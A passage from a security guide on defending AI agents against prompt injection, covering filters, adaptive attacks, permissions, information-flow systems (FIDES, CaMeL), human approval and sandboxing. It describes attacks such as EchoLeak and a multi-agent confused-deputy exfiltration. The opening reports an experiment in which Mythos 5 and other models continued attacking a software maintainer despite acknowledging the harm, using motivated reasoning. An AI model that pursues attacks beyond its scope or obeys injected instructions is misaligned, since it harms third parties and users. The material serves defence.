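Instructions are less dependable when the model is already pursuing something else. After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack on the software maintainer, altering the information given to the model. A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the surrounding program periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and made up to 16 edits. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the model was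 working on the real internet. The model then continued for up to 50 turns while a simulator invented the tool results, so nothing reached the outside world. The researchers also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every sample. Of the six other models in this experiment, all but Opus 5.5 also often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm.

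When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, down from all of them. The prohibition worked far better than information about the victim, but 12% is a high failure rate for an explicit ban, and with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that developers would normally put such a ban in the system prompt or the user's request. A model trained to rank instructions by source might give it more weight there.

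The model's answers may explain why information about the victim had so little effect. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking otherwise. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect it comes from training that favours finishing the task.

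A guideline that depends on the model's judgement of the facts is open to the same kind of reasoning. "Do not send confidential files to people who should not have them" requires the office assistant to decide which files are confidential and who may see them. "Do not send attachments outside the company" leaves the assistant much less to decide, but it will also block some legitimate mail, and a persuasive enough email may still get the assistant to break it.

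For these reasons OWASP treats instructions as a supplement to other controls. SC Media, a security news outlet, reports that OWASP's 2026 guidance has a category for hidden context, which includes system prompts, developer instructions and tool descriptions. Developers should assume that outsiders can discover this text, keep passwords and keys out of it, and never rely on it alone to control who may do what. For example, the model may not follow a line in the office assistant's prompt that reserves payroll questions for managers, so the payroll system should check the user's identity itself.

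### Filters on what goes in and out

MITRE recommends pairing guidelines with guardrails. One such guardrail is a filter that can examine the stranger's email when the office assistant retrieves it, before it joins the prompt, and then block it or cut out the suspicious passage. If the hidden instruction gets through, another filter can search the assistant's reply for account numbers and passwords and redact them. Checks on the tool call itself belong with permissions when ordinary code outside the model enforces them.

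One guardrail in the ATLAS entry is structured output validation, which accepts a model's output only if it fits a fixed format. Suppose one step of a task needs only the renewal date of a contract. If the program accepts nothing except a valid date from the model that reads the contract, a hostile instruction in the document can't reach the next step as text, though the attacker might still cause a wrong date. A check this strict works only for steps with a narrow answer, so it can't protect an email summary.

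Filters that look for hostile or sensitive text have failed in a case much like the office assistant's. MITRE describes EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An instruction in an email could make Copilot search the user's data and send what it found to the attacker, even if the user never opened the email or clicked a link. The attack got past Copilot's defences against prompt injection, its removal of links and its restrictions on loading outside content. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that criminals used it.

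But criminals do work on defeating guardrails. In another case in ATLAS, a group called Storm-2139 used customers' leaked credentials to reach Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. It built tools to bypass the service's filters and supplied them to people who wanted to produce illicit images.

Filters also flag harmless messages, and these false alarms can outnumber the attacks caught when attacks are rare. Suppose the office assistant receives 10,000 emails, of which 10 contain hostile instructions, and its filter catches 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag nine or ten attacks and about 100 legitimate messages, so more than nine in ten warnings will be false. A stricter setting would catch more attacks but also block more legitimate mail. The company would then have to choose between losing messages and asking someone to review the flagged ones.

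Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms, Fable for general use and Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 pass requests on certain topics to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version describes fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but the company chose a wide safety margin that still blocks some benign uses.

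Because the two products share the same weights, a difference between their scores measures the effect of the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, and that the lost tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. It adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests occurred on the fallback model. A filter that sends suspicious requests to a weaker model can therefore give attackers an easier target. These safeguards mainly target users who want help with an attack, but the office assistant's filter involves the same trade-off.

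### Tests by attackers who adapt

Kim and colleagues found 60 defence methods and 51 attack methods in their survey of agent security. How well a defence appears to work depends heavily on how its inventors tested it. They commonly run a fixed set of known attacks against the defence and report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. But a real attacker may know about the defence and change the attack until it works, which is called an adaptive attack.

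*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including prompting techniques, specially trained models and filters. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The defences can still help protect the office assistant despite such a result. The researchers had expertise, computing power and many tries. A stranger who sends one email and never learns what the assistant did with it has much less to work with, and a filter that stops copied attacks will stop many such people. But a company can't tell from a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks how well the filter would stop someone who has bought the same product and practised on it. It helps to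 ask the vendor whether the testers knew how the defence worked and could revise their attacks, and how long they tried.

In line with this, MITRE's advice in the catalogue is to continually evaluate guardrails and have red teams attack them, and to update them as attackers change their methods. A test result therefore goes out of date, because a filter that passed may later fail against an attack that nobody had thought of at the time.

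### Why a rate per attempt misleads

Even a realistic test usually measures the chance that a single attack succeeds, but an attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
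|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a defence stops 99% of attacks, someone who can send the office assistant 100 different emails still has roughly a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and 69 emails are enough for even odds. Cutting the attacker's success rate per attempt to a tenth means they need about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This is a real gain if each attempt costs money or risks discovery, but a small one if a program can write and send the emails for almost nothing.

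The formula assumes independent attempts with the same chance of success, and neither assumption holds exactly. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts. An attacker can also do worse, because some situations are much harder to attack than others. A 1% average could mean that one assistant in 100 obeys every attack and the other 99 obey none. Sending 100 emails to a randomly chosen assistant would then succeed only 1% of the time.

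Measuring the success rate of repeated attempts is therefore better than calculating it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) reports results from a benchmark of strong prompt injections developed by the security company Gray Swan. The attack success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. The formula comes close for ten attempts, predicting 38%, but its prediction of 99% for a hundred is far too high. Some of the test situations evidently resisted attack much better than the average suggests. The model is now a year old, but the pattern is a good reason to want all three figures from a developer. A reader who saw only the 4.7% would badly underestimate a persistent attacker, and applying the formula to it would wrongly suggest that no situation was safe.

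Accidents accumulate in the same way, because an agent can overstep on any task even if nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's 3.1% comes from scenarios in a weakened sandbox, so the rate on ordinary tasks should be much lower. But even at one in 1,000, a company that gives an agent 5,000 tasks a month would have about five incidents.

### Whether prompt injection can be prevented

Prompt injection resembles an older problem with databases. Programs used to paste a visitor's text into a database command, and attackers typed text that changed the command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of the command. A language model has no such separation, which is the basis for arguing that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection. Instructions and data share one prompt, and the model can treat data as instructions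 even when marks separate them.

A stricter rule would not solve the problem either, because useful assistants have to act on what they read. If the user says "do what Anna asks in her last email", the request in Anna's email is the task. Even when an assistant only summarises an email, it has to report that a customer wants an answer by Friday without treating the request as an order. The right response depends on what the user meant, so the model has to judge it, and an attacker can keep searching for text that the model misjudges. This argument applies to models that read trusted and untrusted text together and can then act on it. It doesn't rule out designs, such as the program that accepts only a date, that keep hostile text away from important decisions.

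OWASP has reached a similar practical conclusion. In August, OWASP (2026) updated its list of the ten main risks for applications of language models, drawing on thousands of real incidents, and prompt injection is still at the top. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security firm Citadelo, OWASP's position is that there is no reliable way to prevent prompt injection today, so developers should design the rest of the system on the assumption that someone will eventually fool the model. They should limit the damage by restricting what the model can do and where its output can go. Filtering and other prevention remain worthwhile but have a lower priority.

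An imperfect measure can still prevent most of the harm, as spam filters do. The incident data behind OWASP's top-ten list gives this some support. Citadelo reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. Incident data accounts for a quarter of the weight in the ranking. Prompt injection would drop out of the top ten on incident counts alone, but expert opinion kept it in first place. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams have put so much work into prevention that successful attacks in working systems have become rarer.

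That explanation is plausible, but the count doesn't prove it. Public databases contain only flaws that someone found and reported. If the office assistant forwards an invoice because of white text in an email, the user may never notice, and even if the company notices, it may have no reason to tell anyone. A low count could mean that defences work, that attackers still find older methods easier, or that many successful injections go unrecorded.

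The two positions are compatible, since OWASP denies that protection is guaranteed and the reply concerns how often attacks succeed. But they lead to different decisions about how much access a company should give an agent. Cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.1% matters a great deal to a company worried about an occasional hostile email. But an attacker who sends the same email to a million assistants can still expect about 1,000 successes. Even one success may be unacceptable if the assistant can empty a bank account.

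The defender can partly control how many attempts an attacker gets. If the company blocks a sender after the filter flags three messages, an attacker with a 1% chance per message has about a 3% chance of success before the block, compared with 63% over 100 messages. But the attacker can switch to a new address, so the limit works only if the company recognises that the new messages belong to the same campaign.

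## Permission measures: identity, access and approval

If the stranger's email fools the office assistant, the stranger can reach only the accounts, files and tools that the company has connected to the assistant. Permission measures reduce that reach even when the model obeys the wrong person.

### How an agent gets its authority

An agent can act under its own account or with authority delegated by a user. A program that tidies the company's shared folders every night doesn't act for any one user, so it needs its own account. The office assistant works for one person, Anna, so it can use delegated authority. She signs in to the mail server and agrees that the assistant may read her mail. The server then issues a token, a string of characters that the assistant's program sends with each request. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for this, lets a token cover only certain actions and expire at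 a set time. The assistant never receives Anna's password, and she can cancel the token without changing her password.

Even an agent with borrowed authority should have its own identity. The main official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates and keeping a registry of approved agents and their roles. Services should refuse any agent or key missing from the registry. If the office assistant logged in as Anna, the company couldn't tell her messages from the assistant's in the mail server's records, and couldn't shut out the assistant without shutting out Anna.

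The agencies also want credentials to be short-lived. Attackers steal keys that organisations never change, share among several agents or store carelessly, so a credential should expire when the job is complete. A token that lasts ten minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a configuration file the next day. Short-lived credentials do not stop a prompt injection, because it takes effect while the token is still valid.

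A permission can also be out of date when the agent uses it. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that sorts customer-support tickets checks its permissions once, at start-up, and reuses the result. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can then call account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. The agencies recommend a central service that verifies identity and permission for every request.

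ATLAS splits the advice into three entries, according to whom the agent serves and who shares its tools. Each entry changes the office assistant in a different way.

| ATLAS entry | Where it applies | A weak setting | The corrected setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration (M0026) | The agent has more rights than an ordinary user, or serves several users | One assistant serves the whole company from an account that can open every folder | The account has only the rights its tasks need, and what it may open depends on who is asking |
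| Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration (M0027) | The agent represents one user | The assistant can still open a project folder after Anna has left the project | The assistant's rights come from Anna's account and shrink when hers do, and the company retires the assistant when she leaves |
| AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration (M0028) | Several agents share a tool | The file-search tool runs under its own account and returns payroll files to any agent | The tool takes on the identity and restrictions of the agent that calls it |

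For shared agents, MITRE recommends role-based and attribute-based access control. Role-based control grants rights by job, such as payroll manager. Attribute-based control also depends on facts about the request, so the company could let the assistant open payroll files only for a payroll manager and only during the monthly pay run.

MITRE's entry on tools covers cases where a company may restrict the assistant carefully but then connect it to a search tool that ignores those restrictions. MITRE suggests enforcing the limits in the tool's own configuration or in the server that connects it to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, writes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that such standards let users allow or refuse a tool for each task, or grant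 access to sensitive information only once. The Forum adds that the protocol alone cannot guarantee the security of these controls, which depends on careful implementation.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the original confused deputy in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and when a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

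The agencies describe the same failure in an agent that installs security patches and can write to every part of the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the insider isn't in the IT group that controls them. The remedy is to check the requester's rights as well as the agent's, and to allow only actions that both are permitted to take.

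In another of their scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust the agent's output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can change contracts and approve payments, and the records look normal because every action appears under a trusted identity.

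Checking the requester's rights stops an AI office assistant from giving the payroll file to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. It doesn't stop the assistant from forwarding Anna's invoices to a stranger whose email tells it to. Anna may read her own invoices and send mail to anyone, so an assistant with exactly her rights may do both, and the forwarding passes every identity check. The company also needs a rule based on where the instruction to send the invoices came from.

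### Restricting tools after the agent reads untrusted data

The stranger's attack depends on three abilities that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal never to let one agent have all three at once. For an email agent, that could mean processing only messages from trusted senders, limiting its access to the inbox, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. Each restriction makes the agent less useful; a sales department, for example, needs an assistant that handles messages from unknown senders.

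The ATLAS entry M0030 is less restrictive, because its limits on tools apply only once untrusted data has entered the prompt. To apply them automatically, the surrounding program has to record which text is untrusted. It can label each piece of data and mark the whole prompt as untrusted once it contains an untrusted piece. The program then refuses any consequential action the model proposes, because the action might come from an attacker.

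In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft tested such a rule on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. The attacks are instructions planted in data that the agent's tools return. With rules based on labels, no attack succeeded against an otherwise ordinary agent. But when nobody was attacking, the share of office tasks it completed fell from 75% to 37%, and the share of Slack tasks fell from 93% to 20%. The share of travel tasks it completed hardly changed because most of them used tools that the rules allowed even after the agent had read untrusted text.

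Much of the loss occurs because one untrusted email taints everything that follows, even when the next step doesn't depend on its content. If Anna asks the assistant to forward her three newest emails to Ben, she has already chosen the action and the recipient, so the assistant doesn't need to read the messages before forwarding them.

### FIDES, step by step

Costa and colleagues built FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions so that the prompt stays trusted for longer.

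Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a combination of pieces is trusted only if every piece is. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and only people on every piece's list may read a combination. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

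A policy then checks each tool call. One rule allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. Another allows the agent to send information only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers. Suppose Anna asks the assistant to summarise her three newest emails, including the stranger's, and send the summary to Ben.

1. Anna's request enters the planning model's prompt with the label "trusted".
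2. The planning model calls the mail tool. The program around the tool labels the text of all three emails as untrusted.
3. FIDES stores the text in a variable outside the prompt and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
4. The planning model passes that name to a second, quarantined model and asks for a summary. The quarantined model reads the stranger's instruction but has no tools with which to carry it out. FIDES stores its summary in another variable, also labelled untrusted.
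5. The planning model calls the messaging tool with Ben as the recipient and the second variable as the text. The policy finds that the choice of tool and recipient came from a trusted prompt, and allows the call.

The stranger can still spoil the summary, for example by getting the quarantined model to leave it empty, but can't add a second recipient because the planning model never reads the email. If the planning model read the variable's contents, its prompt would become untrusted and the policy would block the message to Ben.

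The example applies only the rule on trusted decisions. The rule on permitted readers would have blocked the summary, because Ben didn't receive the stranger's email and so isn't on its list of readers. Costa and colleagues point out that a company can leave out that rule if it assumes that a disclosure requested in a trusted prompt is intentional.

Some tasks do depend on what an email contains. If Anna asks the assistant to look for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar, the planning model's next step depends on whether there is one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and the policy can let the planning model use that answer because one bit is too small to hold an instruction. Another query then copies the date and names into the calendar tool without showing them to the planning model, though an attacker could still cause a false calendar entry.

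Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without these restricted answers, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attack figures below are counts, and the other columns give the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
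| FIDES, no policy | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding the text prevented most attacks, but the policy was needed to stop the rest, because nothing else kept the planning model from opening a variable and obeying the text inside. The zeros come from a manual review. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the policy, but the researchers removed them because they were cases such as a blocked call or an action that the policy permits.

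Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without the policy and 42% with it. FIDES completed 50% with the policy, recovering only about a fifth of the loss. Many of the remaining failures were intended. Many banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

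### CaMeL and agents that call other agents

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from reading more strictly. Its planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent reads any data. For Anna's request, the program would fetch three emails, have a quarantined model summarise them and send the result to Ben. An interpreter then runs the program line by line. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, explains that the interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks these tags against the company's policies at each tool call.

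If the plan contains a choice, such as "if there is a meeting request, add it to the calendar", untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step that the planning model didn't write. The drawback is that the planning model needs the format of each tool's results in advance, because it writes the code that will read them.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentDojo to systems in which a coordinating agent gives work to specialised ones. It tested five models, each on 949 combinations of task and attack. When every agent ran CaMeL, the attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any added defence. The paper cautions that this result may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks, because attackers who adapt have succeeded against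 every leading model in a large test.

The agents also completed fewer tasks with CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models seem to handle planning in advance better, so this loss may continue to shrink.

In these tests, CaMeL protected the plan but had no policies on where data could go. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of tasks it completes in AgentDojo's banking setting. A company that reads that such a system is both secure and useful therefore needs to know which protections were active.

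The few attacks that still worked against CaMeL all used the same gap between agents. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie, a colleague, on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent correctly treats the result as untrusted data, but then includes the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats everything in that request as a trusted order from its user. Although each agent follows its own rules, the third becomes a confused deputy for the attacker, planning an email to the attacker as well as the Slack message to Julie.

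The researchers' repair gives each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter refuses to run a call if its instruction contains anything that came from a tool. No attack succeeded against this version with any of the five models, but the repair lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

Even a strict interpreter can lose track of information. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it in a branch that depends on a secret. Garby and colleagues show how a program could still reveal whether a bank balance is above some threshold. If the program changes a variable only when the balance is low, a high balance leaves the variable with its old value and no secret mark, so a later line can send an email that depends on that value. An attacker who can't write the plan would find this hard to exploit, but it is still a reason to want a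 proof that the tracking is complete. Garby and colleagues provide a machine-checked proof for their own system. An agent built on that system resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs in the banking setting and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off.

### Checking the contents of a tool call

Simpler checks inspect a tool call without tracing where its contents came from. MITRE's ATLAS entry on validation (M0033) recommends using checks outside the agent to enforce a fixed format on the inputs and outputs of the agent's tools and data sources, scan for sensitive information, and remove possible injections and unsafe code.

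For the office assistant, the mail tool might accept only one recipient from the address book, plain text and up to two attachments from the current project's folder. The program rejects any other call before it reaches the mail server. Checks can also limit what a tool returns. A calendar tool might return only a title, a time and a list of names, so that hidden instructions in the invitation's description never enter the prompt. These checks require few resources and also catch honest mistakes, such as a date in the wrong year.

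A call can have the correct format and still do harm. Kim and colleagues list malicious data injection separately from prompt injection because the attacker supplies a false value and no instruction. If a forged invoice gives the attacker's bank account number, the assistant may copy that number into a payment request. The number has the right length and a valid check digit, so format validation accepts it. The company would catch the fraud only by comparing the number with the one on file for that supplier.

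Vendors and developers have built many of these checks separately, so a company that uses several agent products may have to rewrite its rules for each one. On 2 September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. It says the standard extends its advice on agents' risks, identity and testing towards practical enforcement while an agent runs. OWASP also reports there that Excessive Agency, the risk of giving an agent too much power, now ranks third in its list for language model applications. A shared standard could make controls on agents easier to compare and reuse, but each company will still have to decide what its agents may do.

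### Human approval

For actions that are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid, the ATLAS entry M0029 recommends that the user or another responsible person give approval before the agent acts. The approver can be a technician or someone who knows the business. A separate auditing agent may help prepare the decision, but a human should make it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. A person should review any request to delete logs before the agent carries it out. The agencies also insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an injected instruction could cause the office assistant to treat forwarding invoices as routine and skip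 approval.

Anna can catch a message to the wrong Mike only if the dialogue box shows the full address and the attachment. The surrounding program should take these details from the tool call, because the model's description might be as vague as "send the contract to Mike" and, after a prompt injection, might be false.

Too many approval requests tire the approver. Costa and colleagues mention confirmation fatigue and social engineering as known weaknesses of relying on confirmation. The Frontier Model Forum says that approvals users ignore or click through may create an illusion of oversight, and that the problem grows when several agents work in parallel and nobody can review each output. Attackers can also manipulate the approver. OWASP's separate list of risks for agents, summarised in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, includes abusing people's trust in an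 agent to obtain unsafe approvals.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests. Most of what a coding agent proposes is probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test would insert some harmful requests and count how many people refuse them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which may suit code that they can inspect and undo, but not irreversible actions such as sending an email.

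People do heed some warnings, however. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million browser warnings for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, but fewer than a quarter of those about malware or phishing. Certificate warnings often appeared on harmless sites, so users may have learned to disregard them.

Risk-based approval is meant to keep requests rare enough that people can give each one proper attention. MITRE advises matching the amount of oversight to the consequences. Minor, repetitive tasks may need very little, while an agent in a system with serious consequences may need approval from several people in different organisations. The agencies propose classifying actions by their likely impact, how likely they are to go wrong and whether they can be reversed. They suggest requiring agreement among several agents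 when the stakes are moderate, and a human decision as well when the stakes are high.

Suppose the office assistant makes 100 tool calls a day, four of which send something outside the company, and Anna is willing to spend ten minutes a day on approvals. If the assistant asks about every call, she has six seconds for each. If it asks only about the four, she has two and a half minutes for each and can open the attachment before she approves it. The assistant can make the other 96 calls without her because they are searches, drafts and messages to colleagues.

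Approval depends on classifying actions correctly. A calendar entry that can include an outside guest and a long description can carry the same information as an email, even though creating one looks minor. Saving a note to memory sends no data out, but a false note can affect every later task. A series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something the approver would have refused, such as copying one file at a time into a folder that outsiders can open. Classifying an action by everything the tool can do is safer than classifying it by the tool's usual purpose.

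### What permissions cannot settle

Permissions do not stop an agent from doing harm with access it is supposed to have. If the office assistant is allowed to reply to customers, it can send a customer the wrong price. Microsoft similarly describes agents that work as designed but still take steps a person would be unlikely to approve, because the limits were unclear or the permissions too broad.

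Narrower permissions help only as far as the task allows. An assistant that books one meeting needs only a calendar, but one that "handles my correspondence while I'm away" needs the mailbox, the files, the address book and the right to send. Granting each permission only when a step needs it, and withdrawing it right after, would reduce exposure. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as an open research question, because much of an agent's value lies in recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox. If Anna had to grant access every morning, she might stop using the assistant or give it permanent access to everything.

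Data-flow rules also block requests like "do what Carla asks in her last email", because FIDES treats the email as untrusted. The company could label mail from colleagues as trusted, since a mail server can verify a sender's address. This would make the assistant more useful, but an attacker who took over Carla's account could then give the assistant orders. Costa and colleagues assume that correct labels are available, but in a real company somebody has to choose a label for every source of data.

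For now, the agencies advise keeping agents away from such work, using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice to individuals after an incident with an agent. Taken literally, the advice would rule out assistants that read company mail, which many businesses already use. A company that uses one anyway can follow another of the agencies' recommendations and split the work among agents with separate roles. One agent could read strangers' messages but have no permission to send anything, and another could send mail without ever seeing the strangers' text. The split protects the company only if the program between them passes the first agent's output along as data, because the attack on the job-applicant system worked by turning such output into an instruction.

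## Environment measures: isolation, supply chain, memory and resource limits

Permission checks apply to an agent's tool calls. If the agent can also write and run programs, those programs can open files and contact other machines without making any tool calls to check. When the office assistant writes a program to add up the figures in a stranger's spreadsheet, the damage the program can do depends on the machine it runs on.

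*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator". An agent may need isolation even if its developer never meant it to run code. MITRE describes a study that found 20 flaws across 11 frameworks for building language model applications. An attacker could exploit these flaws through prompt injection to run code on the application's server.

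### How a sandbox limits a program

A sandbox limits which files a program can access. The office assistant's program might be allowed to read the folder with the spreadsheet and write to an empty output folder, but have no access to Anna's other documents or stored keys.

The sandbox also limits which network destinations the code inside it can reach. Adding up a column of numbers needs no connection. A coding agent often has to download software packages, so its developer might allow one package server and block everything else. A proxy, a program outside the sandbox that all network traffic must pass through, can enforce this rule.

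Process isolation separates a program from other programs on the same machine. Containers share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. The kernel also keeps the containers apart, so a flaw in it can expose the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. A hostile program that takes over this kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that simulates the hardware, which usually has fewer points to attack. Virtual machines start more slowly and use more memory, so a company that runs thousands of short tasks may prefer containers. Some companies run containers inside virtual machines to get both barriers.

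Finally, MITRE recommends building the container or virtual machine from a clean base image before each run. This removes any hostile code left by one spreadsheet before the agent opens the next. Rebuilding doesn't protect the run in progress or remove anything the agent has saved outside that environment, such as a false memory.

### Why file and network limits belong together

Suppose the stranger's spreadsheet causes the office assistant to write and run a hostile program.

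| Limits in place | What the program can still do |
|---|---|
| Neither | Read Anna's files and send them to the stranger |
| Files only | Send out the spreadsheet, or download more hostile code |
| Network only | Delete or alter Anna's files, or change a program that later runs outside the sandbox |
| Both | Return a wrong total |

Two demonstrations in ATLAS show how limits on file access and network access differ. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a PDF that made Anthropic's computer-use agent run a command to delete the user's files. The command needed no network connection, so only a file limit would have contained it. In 2025 Backslash Security used a web page to make the coding tool Cursor try to send out configuration files containing credentials. Either a file limit or a network limit could have stopped that attack. MITRE notes that Cursor asked the user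 before running the command.

Anthropic gave similar reasons for using both limits when it introduced a sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025. A compromised agent could send out private keys without the network limit, or escape the sandbox and reach the network if the file limit were missing. In the company's own use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because actions inside the boundary no longer needed approval.

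Fewer prompts are a benefit when users accept nearly all of them anyway. But the figure measures only interruptions, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The Frontier Model Forum argues that an injection with little effect in a tightly sandboxed agent could lead to data theft in one with broad access to files and stored credentials. It infers this from how the systems work and gives no measured attack success rate.

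The case for sandboxing rests mainly on decades of experience with operating systems, because academic tests don't yet provide enough evidence. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies that attacked agents and published their materials. Most of the evidence concerned attacks on prompts, memory and tools in single-agent systems, and few studies tested defences against attackers who adapt.

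### Separating the agent's own parts

MITRE's entry on segmentation (M0032) also recommends boundaries between an agent's tools and data sources. For example, the office assistant's mail token can stay in a separate process that accepts only requests to read or send a message. The spreadsheet program then has no access to the token, even if it takes over its own container.

Keeping an assistant and its credentials in the same container is riskier than keeping them apart. In January 2026 the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control interfaces for ClawdBot, a personal assistant that people run on their own devices, exposed on the public internet. MITRE reports that some required no login. In at least one case, O'Reilly gained full control of the assistant's container. The container may have protected the rest of the machine, but the exposed assistants' configuration files held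 credentials for services such as Slack and Telegram. An intruder could have used them to read and send the owners' messages without leaving the container.

### Checking models, tools and data before use

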